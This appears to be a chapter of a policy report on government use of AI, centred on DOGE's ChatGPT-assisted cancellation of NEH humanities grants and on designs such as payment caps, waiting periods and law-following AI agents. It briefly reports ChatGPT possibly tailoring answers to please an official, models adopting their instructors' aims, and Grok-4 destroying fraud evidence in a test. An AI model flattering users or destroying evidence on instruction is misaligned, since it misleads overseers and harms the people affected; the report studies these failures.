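The mass termination of US humanities grants in 2025 shows how much outsiders can learn about a decision made with AI, and how long learning it can take. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, funds research, archives and public programmes. Outside experts and an advisory council assess each application before the agency's chair decides.

In early 2025, NEH staff rated the grants awarded under President Biden by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had told agencies to stop funding. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived on 12 March. Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, found that neither had previous experience in government or managing grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions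 for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot".

Fox then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel, including ones that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He gave it more than 1,100 short project descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation, and to keep the answer under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he later testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

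| Project | ChatGPT's answer | Explanation it gave |
|---|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | Yes | The industry had influenced city officials; the answer ended "#DEI" |
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans | Yes | The event had "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Yes | The project recognised these veterans' contributions |
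| Discussions of war literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | The project "focuses on veterans" |

The two veterans' projects are nearly a matched pair, but they differ in more than ethnicity, so an auditor would want to run one description with and without the words "Chinese American". Fox's testimony made that test less necessary. When a lawyer asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race."

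ChatGPT's explanations are weaker evidence of why it gave its answers. A language model writes its text in order, and Fox's prompt required "Yes" or "No" first, so the explanation that followed could not have produced the answer. McMahon suggested, but did not find, that ChatGPT might have sensed that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him.

Fox copied the explanations into the lists he gave to the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, without telling him where they came from. On 1 April McDonald wrote that grants with no DEI component should continue, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Over three days, DOGE sent termination notices to more than 1,400 grantees. Only about 40 of the Biden-era grants survived. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026),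 a brief for one side, says that 97% of the agency's active grants had been terminated by 3 April, 22 days after the DOGE employees arrived.

The notices carried McDonald's name, which DOGE staff had typed in. The version McMahon reproduced in her ruling told grantees that their work no longer served the agency's priorities and that they had not complied with their grant terms, but it did not mention ChatGPT.

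### What the lawsuit revealed

Scholarly associations and individual grantees sued in May 2025. In July, McMahon temporarily suspended the terminations and barred the agency from spending the money on anything else. The evidence at that point contained nothing about ChatGPT and little about DOGE's role. She held that the grantees had not yet shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority.

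The government at first produced 27 documents and said they were the complete record. None showed who had chosen the grants or how. In December McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, and in January 2026 it handed over about 3,700 more. The government held back another 96 as privileged, and McMahon ordered it to produce those too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The grantees' lawyers also questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath. In March McMahon allowed the plaintiffs to repost videos of the DOGE employees' testimony online, according to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

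On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful. She found that the government had punished grantees for their viewpoints and for their perceived association with Biden, had discriminated by race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics, and had let DOGE make decisions it had no legal authority to make. She also rejected the idea that ChatGPT was responsible for the discrimination, holding that AI-generated classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" once officials adopt them.

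Using ChatGPT made the discrimination easier to prove. In hundreds of cases, its written explanation showed that a project's connection with a particular race, sex or other protected characteristic was the only reason for the classification. If Fox had read the descriptions and made up his own mind, the lawyers would have had to rely mostly on his memory.

The evidence that DOGE had taken over the decision came mainly from people. McDonald's email was especially damaging to the government, and NEH staff had told grantees that DOGE was responsible. The agency's chief information officer wrote to one grantee that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening". If AI agents had chosen the grants and sent the notices without involving NEH staff, the court would not have had the reluctant chair's objection as evidence.

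Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald used the messaging app Signal, and messages that might have mattered as evidence have disappeared. Fox and Cavanaugh testified that they did the substantive work by email or on official phones, a claim nobody can now fully check. McMahon declined to impose penalties because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence. McDonald also could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others that seemed similar.

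The ruling came 400 days after Fox sent most of the notices. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw them but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. Payment might require a separate case in another court. The government appealed in July. A later ruling could not restore the year's leave that some scholars had taken from teaching to do the funded work.

### Does AI make failures less visible?

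The grantees knew at once that they had lost their money. Many failures are harder to notice, and *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI can make them less visible without making them rarer.

Niu begins with imperial China, where the emperor made the final decisions but could not read every report. Officials who chose what he saw and drafted his decisions gained much of the real power. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs at first carried urgent military messages and eventually decided which reports reached the emperor first. Earlier, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer at court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. After that, officials were afraid to contradict him.

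In Niu's account, AI systems that search files, rank documents and draft decisions now hold a similar position. Approving a well-written draft takes much less effort than checking the records behind it, so officials come to depend on the system. An agency may also correct errors internally before they become public. This can help the people affected, but legislators and journalists may never learn that the system is faulty.

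Niu tested part of this argument by comparing countries from 2016 to 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. That fits the theory, but the same pattern would appear if capable governments made fewer mistakes. Niu calls the test a "plausibility probe" and does not claim to measure how safe the systems are.

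The humanities case only partly supports the theory. McDonald received a finished list whose origins were hidden from him, but he noticed that some of the reasons were poor and objected. He lacked the power to change the outcome, and better information about ChatGPT would not have given him that power.

### What can outsiders obtain?

Several outside bodies can demand evidence about an automated decision in the United States, but each faces obstacles.

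| Who is asking | What they can get | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Published inventories of agencies' AI uses | Short entries and broad exclusions |
| Anyone who makes a public records request | Agency documents, which may include prompts and outputs | Delay, and exemptions for classified material, trade secrets and internal deliberations |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records, and documents from its contractors | The president can dismiss them |
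| Congress and the Government Accountability Office | Agency records and testimony | Agencies may resist, and the majority party controls most subpoenas |
| Courts | Documents and sworn testimony | Someone must sue first, and disputes over evidence take months |

A published inventory would probably not have alerted anyone to Fox's work, because the federal inventory excludes AI that DOGE brought into agencies. It also lists uses rather than individual decisions, so readers of an entry for "a chatbot that summarises text" would not learn that an official had used it to choose grants.

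Public records law has a similar gap. In another case, the government told the Supreme Court that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover DOGE because its authority was "purely advisory". McMahon found that DOGE's authority at the NEH was not purely advisory. If the government's argument succeeds, officials can keep records from the public by letting a formally advisory body make decisions.

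Prompts may also disappear before anyone asks for them. US law requires agencies to preserve records of their decisions, and a prompt used to select grants should count as such a record. Officials who do government business through a personal messaging account must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. But McDonald testified that he was unaware of any duty to keep personal text messages, and an official who uses a private chatbot account may leave no copy at the agency. Fox's questions and answers happened to survive in a spreadsheet. A system that automatically saved every prompt, answer and model version would not depend on luck, though someone with enough access could still switch it off. Berulis alleged that this happened to a monitoring tool at the labor board.

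Similar problems arise when agencies use AI to write regulations. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern in July that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. US agencies generally have to give reasons for a new regulation and respond to significant public comments. Suppose a model summarises 50,000 comments and omits 200 that point out the same technical flaw. The official who signs the regulation may never hear of the flaw. An auditor can find the omission by comparing the comments with the summary, but not from the finished regulation alone.

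McMahon's approach would help such an auditor. She held that the record given to a court must include everything that decision-makers considered "directly or indirectly", and she treated the use of AI tools as part of that record. But other courts do not have to follow her, and agencies may argue that prompts and drafts are confidential deliberations.

### Which losses can better audit make up for?

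Auditing is a good substitute for caseworkers who notice mistakes. A caseworker sees a few hundred files, but an auditor with access to the whole database can search every file for people who share a name or have no recorded date of return. An audit can also expose favouritism that was once spread across thousands of separate decisions. However, the mistakes and favouritism remain until someone makes the agency correct them.

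Outside audits can replace only some of the witnesses. If each official has a 2% chance of reporting an abuse, as assumed earlier, cutting 70 officials to five lowers the chance that anyone reports it from 76% to 10%. An audit would need about a 73% chance of finding the abuse on its own to bring the overall chance of detection back to 76%. Few audits are likely to be that good at finding something nobody has told the auditor to look for. Many investigations start with a tip from an insider, who can also explain why a change was made and where the evidence is.

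Audit does even less to replace officials who delay or refuse an order. An auditor who reads the log the next morning can tell a judge when the program stopped 5,000 payments, but the claimants have already lost their money. The prospect of an audit may deter an official who fears a court or a later government. It will have little effect on a leader who is willing to act openly. It will also have little effect on one whose order is cruel but legal, because the auditor may find that the system did what the law allowed.

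## Should delay and refusal be built into automated government?

An audit cannot undo the harm to 5,000 people who spent weeks without money. A government would have to deliberately build delays and required approvals into its systems to keep some of the protection that slow offices and reluctant officials used to provide. That is worth doing only if implementation slack did more good than harm, or if designers can keep the useful part.

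### The case against slack

Voters elect governments to change things. If a minister wins an election on a promise to tighten a benefit and parliament passes the law, an official who stalls it is overriding both the voters and parliament. The official is unelected, and covert resistance leaves voters with nobody to hold responsible.

Rozenshtein sets out, but rejects, an American version of this argument. The Supreme Court has stressed that the president and vice president are the only officials elected by the whole nation, and that the president must oversee the execution of the laws. On this view, software that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would make government more democratic. But voters also elect Congress, and the president has to carry out the laws it passes, so the argument supports only obedience to lawful policy.

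Some people want automation because it would bring officials under control. In the Washington Examiner's *AI can help fix America's quasi-deep state*, James Rogan, a former US foreign service officer, wants President Trump to use AI to shrink the workforce and ensure that the remaining officials are loyal and carry out his policies. Rogan would also pay them more and select them on merit, as Singapore does. But Rogan himself blames the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons on agencies that told President George W. Bush what he wanted to hear, and a more loyal workforce might do that more often.

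Officials have also used slack to preserve injustice. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. A year later it told school authorities to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", and many Southern officials used the vague deadline to do almost nothing. Several states passed pupil placement laws, which let school boards assign children one at a time by criteria that did not mention race, such as academic preparation. A Black family that objected often had to go through the board's own appeals before suing, and a family that won might get only one child moved. Ten years after the first ruling, little more than 1% of Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children.

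Those school boards used time, discretion and thousands of separate decisions to evade the courts, which were trying to protect the public. A single automated rule for assigning pupils would have been much easier to challenge.

Delay also harms people who are waiting for help. If an agency takes ten working days longer than necessary to approve each of 5,000 new claims, the applicants wait a total of 50,000 extra days for their money. That is comparable to the 70,000 days without benefits that the batch job caused in the earlier example, but slow approvals rarely lead to an urgent lawsuit.

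*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that AI could reduce the need for slow procedures. Courts and Congress could use AI to judge whether an agency had decided well, instead of checking mainly whether it had followed the right steps. If developers could align AI with the public good, government would need less oversight. Models in the tests described earlier fell far short of that condition, often adopting the aims of whoever wrote their instructions. The paper also warns of "values laundering", in which software makes a political choice look like a neutral calculation.

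### The case for slack

Slack gives people with the authority to stop an order time to do so. In the earlier example, ten officers had cut off 1,400 of 5,000 claimants by the time the court intervened, while the batch job had cut off all 5,000. A legislature usually needs longer than a court, and voters longer still. Such a delay leaves the final decision to institutions entitled to make it, which answers part of the democratic objection.

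A grossly unlawful order is also harder to carry out when it requires many people's cooperation, even if most of them obey. Rozenshtein suggests that "bureaucratic slack, professional independence, expert dissent" may be part of what prevents tyranny. Niu treats an unusually smooth process as a warning sign in itself.

Slack also prevents full enforcement, and Rozenshtein warned that full enforcement could make laws harsher than Congress intended. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that DNA matching and facial recognition are dangerous because they detect crime too well. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which continuous speed monitoring could have produced more than 500 tickets for a typical driver on a one-hour trip. Hartzog and colleagues add that perfect enforcement could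 make civil disobedience, such as Martin Luther King's, impossible. They concede that police discretion also lets officers single out minority drivers, and that automation could reduce this.

These arguments mostly concern different kinds of orders. Slack is hardest to defend when it delays help or a lawful reform, and easiest when it delays a large, harmful action that would be difficult to reverse. Accidental slack can delay both kinds, but a deliberate delay could be limited to the second.

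### Slowness by design

Engineers already slow some systems down on purpose. In *Desirable Inefficiency*, Ohm and Frankle describe how IEX, a US stock exchange, sends every trade through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This delays each trade by 350 microseconds, enough to reduce the advantage of traders who profit by reacting faster than everyone else.

IEX could have added the same delay much more cheaply in software. But nobody can shorten a cable by changing code, and an inspector can trace it in a few hours. Ohm and Frankle imagine a regulator keeping a box of such cable in its own machine room. They also note that designers can adjust a delay to the risk. For example, an iPhone locks for one minute after the fifth wrong passcode and for an hour after the ninth. Ohm and Frankle want governments to consider similar delays in their own systems.

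Hartzog and colleagues divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that a government that speeds up one stage should preserve human judgment or delay in another. In Modesto, California, cameras flagged about 40 possible red-light violations a day, and the police officer who checked them rejected about a fifth. Iowa City went further and drafted an ordinance that barred automated traffic enforcement unless an officer saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot.

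### A benefits agency with a 1% cap

Suppose an agency pays a benefit to 100,000 people, and the law lets it stop payments to at most 1% of them, or 1,000 people, in any week without outside approval. About 300 people a week leave the benefit because they die, recover or find work. They count towards the cap, since officials could otherwise get round it by recording living claimants as dead. The agency can therefore stop payments to about 700 other people a week without approval.

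A minister then orders the agency to stop paying 5,000 people who spend too long abroad. The table assumes that the agency stops paying 700 of them on the first day of each five-day week. As before, a court order restores every benefit at the end of the day on which the judge issues it.

| | No cap | 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| People affected, order after 14 working days | 5,000 | 2,100 |
| People affected, order after 7 working days | 5,000 | 1,400 |
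| Total working days without benefit, order after 14 | 70,000 | 18,900 |
| Total working days without benefit, order after 7 | 35,000 | 6,300 |
| When the agency finishes if no court intervenes | First day | Start of the eighth week |

The cap also means that the first 700 people can warn the other 4,300.

But the cap slows legitimate action too. Suppose the agency discovers that a criminal gang is collecting $300 a week on each of 3,000 false claims. At 700 claims a week, the agency needs five batches to stop them all, and it pays the gang $1.5 million in the meantime. If parliament abolished the benefit entirely, the agency would need 100 weeks to comply. Outside approval is meant for cases like these. An approver could check a sample of the false claims in a day or two, or confirm that parliament had passed the law.

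Whether the cap works depends largely on who the approver is. A minister who can appoint and dismiss the approver will get approval. An approver with no deadline could block any policy by waiting, so the law should set a deadline, perhaps five working days, and say what happens if the approver misses it. If silence counts as approval, a minister can get policies through by sending more requests than the approver can read. If silence counts as refusal, the approver can block a policy without giving a reason, which brings back covert resistance.

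A percentage cap also gives small groups little protection, because the agency could still cut off 600 members of one ethnic minority in a single week. A separate cap for each minority would require the agency to record everyone's ethnicity, creating the kind of list that the German occupiers used in the Netherlands. It would be safer to require approval for any new rule that stops payments to more than, say, 100 people in total, however the agency divides them into batches. The cap must also cover deep cuts, or the agency could evade it by reducing everyone's payment to one cent.

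A cap only slows removals. At 700 a week, a government could still remove 36,400 people in a year if nobody objected or had the power to stop it.

If the cap is a setting in the agency's own software, an engineer can switch it off in minutes. Moving the cap outside the agency is hard, because the agency can stop a payment by not sending it. A separate payments office would have to keep last week's list and pay everyone on it until it received a valid instruction to stop. It would reject any stop instructions beyond the cap. A leader would then need to control both organisations to exceed the cap, though in the United States the president could try to replace the heads of both. The payments office would also keep paying some people by mistake. The cap should not apply to restoring benefits, so that the agency could obey a court order at once.

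### Waiting periods and two signatures

With a waiting period, the agency announces an action and its system blocks it until a set date. The notice rule in the US data-matching law already works roughly this way. A 1996 law also requires agencies to send major regulations to Congress and generally wait 60 days before the regulations take effect. However, that law covers only regulations, and a new instruction to an existing database may not count as one.

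Waiting costs money when the action is justified. If the 5,000 claimants each receive $300 a week and all the cuts are correct, a 30-day wait costs about $6.4 million. Notice can also help a fraudster move money, and a wait before suspending a dangerous doctor's licence could be deadly. The law would therefore need an emergency exception, which would give leaders an obvious way to avoid the wait. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could make emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. A similar limit could make urgent suspensions temporary, but it would not help with irreversible acts, such as deleting the only copy of a record.

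Dual approval means that the system acts only after two people have separately agreed. If each has a 20% chance of refusing an unlawful order and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 36%. If each also wrongly refuses 5% of proper orders, together they will block nearly 10% of proper orders. The second approval may add nothing if both people owe their jobs to the same minister. A system administrator who can give one person two accounts could remove the safeguard.

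The EU's AI Act includes a form of built-in delay and refusal. Two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The EU postponed the requirement in 2026, along with the act's other oversight duties, and it does not apply yet.

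### Automatic obedience to courts and reports to legislatures

In their 2026 research agenda on AI in the executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI comply automatically with court orders. A court might send a digitally signed order specifying which rule to suspend and for whom, and the agency's system would restore those people's benefits without waiting for an official. Automatic compliance could prevent a repeat of what happened at the Social Security Administration, where DOGE staff kept access to some data after a judge had blocked it.

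This would work for an order to reactivate 5,000 records, but much less well for an order that somebody has to interpret, such as one to give each claimant a fair hearing. The system would also have to recognise appeals and stays, and after *Trump v. CASA* it would need to identify exactly whom each order covers. It would carry out a mistaken order as fast as a correct one. The agency's engineers could still disconnect the system, although the court would then have clear evidence of disobedience.

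O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether AI systems could send real-time updates to congressional committees, answer subpoenas automatically and report wrongdoing to Congress themselves. An update might give the new rule, the number of people affected and the name of the official who approved it. Updates would not delay anything, and they would have few drawbacks apart from the risk to confidential information. But an agency could classify the updates or stop sending them, and a committee whose majority supports the president might ignore them. Congress could instead approve each AI system for particular functions, which would give it a veto but also delay harmless systems. In May 2026 these were still research questions.

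### Law-following AI

Caps and waiting periods slow good and bad orders alike. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that would serve their superiors loyally but refuse to break important laws, such as core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The paper contrasts these with "AI henchmen", whose main reason to obey the law is to keep their bosses out of trouble. The idea is more practical now that models can read laws in ordinary language. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code.

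O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who will go blind without daily medicine. The warden, angry at a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note to stop the doses. Under US law the prisoner can sue the warden for damages, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the state has immunity, and the medical staff were deceived.

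In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want the government to test before deployment whether agents obey the law even when someone instructs them not to, and to bar those that fail from sensitive roles. Courts could cancel directives that came from lawless agents, and Congress could require government agents to run on chips that accept only certified models. *Law-Following AI* proposes imposing legal duties on the agents themselves without making them legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* compares this status with that of certain entities in Spanish law.

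Testing in advance matters because lawsuits are a weak deterrent in government. At a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, few disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

The hardest problem is deciding whose reading of the law the agent should follow. An agent that relied on its own reading might reach conclusions no court would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule if no one bribed the judge, but many legal questions about the executive never reach a court. If the agent accepts the president's legal interpretations, as Trump ordered executive branch employees to do in 2025, a president can overcome its refusal by declaring an order lawful. If Congress requires the agent to reject those interpretations,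 that requirement may intrude on the president's constitutional authority. *Law-Following AI* leaves this question open.

Courts would gain power too. If one district judge could change how every government agent read the law, one mistaken ruling would affect them all. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Designers would also have to choose which laws an agent must follow and how strictly. In two runs of *I must delete the evidence*, Grok-4 destroyed evidence of fraud but kept evidence of violence, so a model may obey some laws and break others. The Cambridge scholars warned that an agent that obeyed every law perfectly could bring back the problem of perfect enforcement. They also asked whether an agent should follow a law's literal text or its purpose, a question on which judges disagree.

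O'Keefe and colleagues say perhaps the most significant objection to their plan for law-following AI agents is that testing could slow the adoption of AI and hold back useful public services. They still prefer the plan to banning AI agents from government, partly because the government may need trusted AI to supervise other AI. But law-following agents would still carry out cruel orders that are legal, and might miss unlawful orders split into innocent-looking tasks. The law would also have to forbid agencies from switching to a more obedient model, and someone outside the agency would have to enforce that rule.

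### Can the executive remove the restraint?

Open rules have a clear advantage over covert resistance. Everyone can see and debate a 30-day wait, the legislature can change it, and it binds governments of every party. An official who dislikes a lawful policy cannot secretly stretch the 30 days into a year, the way the Southern school boards stretched "deliberate speed" into a decade.

But leaders can also learn from a published rule what to avoid. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that compliance systems for government AI complicate the usual view that procedures control officials by making violations visible and punishable. If a safeguard applies only to rules that affect at least 100 people, a new government can write several rules that affect 99 each. Covert resistance is harder to plan around, because a leader does not know in advance which official will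 stall.

A government can also repeal the restraint. If the cap exists only in an internal directive, a new president can cancel it on the first day. A statute would be harder to cancel, but Rozenshtein doubts that Congress would pass one, since the president could veto it and both parties like presidential power when they hold it. The president could also read the statute narrowly or classify the systems it covers. If it did pass, the obstacles to passing it would also protect it from repeal. A British government with a secure majority in Parliament could remove such a law much more easily.

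Making the rule very hard to repeal would limit democratic choice, because it would bind later governments that voters elected to change things. Applying the rule only to mass actions that take something away from people would reduce this problem. Lawmakers could also require that any change to the cap, including its repeal, take effect only after 30 days. A government that wanted to stop 5,000 payments overnight would then have to announce a month ahead that it was removing the rule that prevented this.
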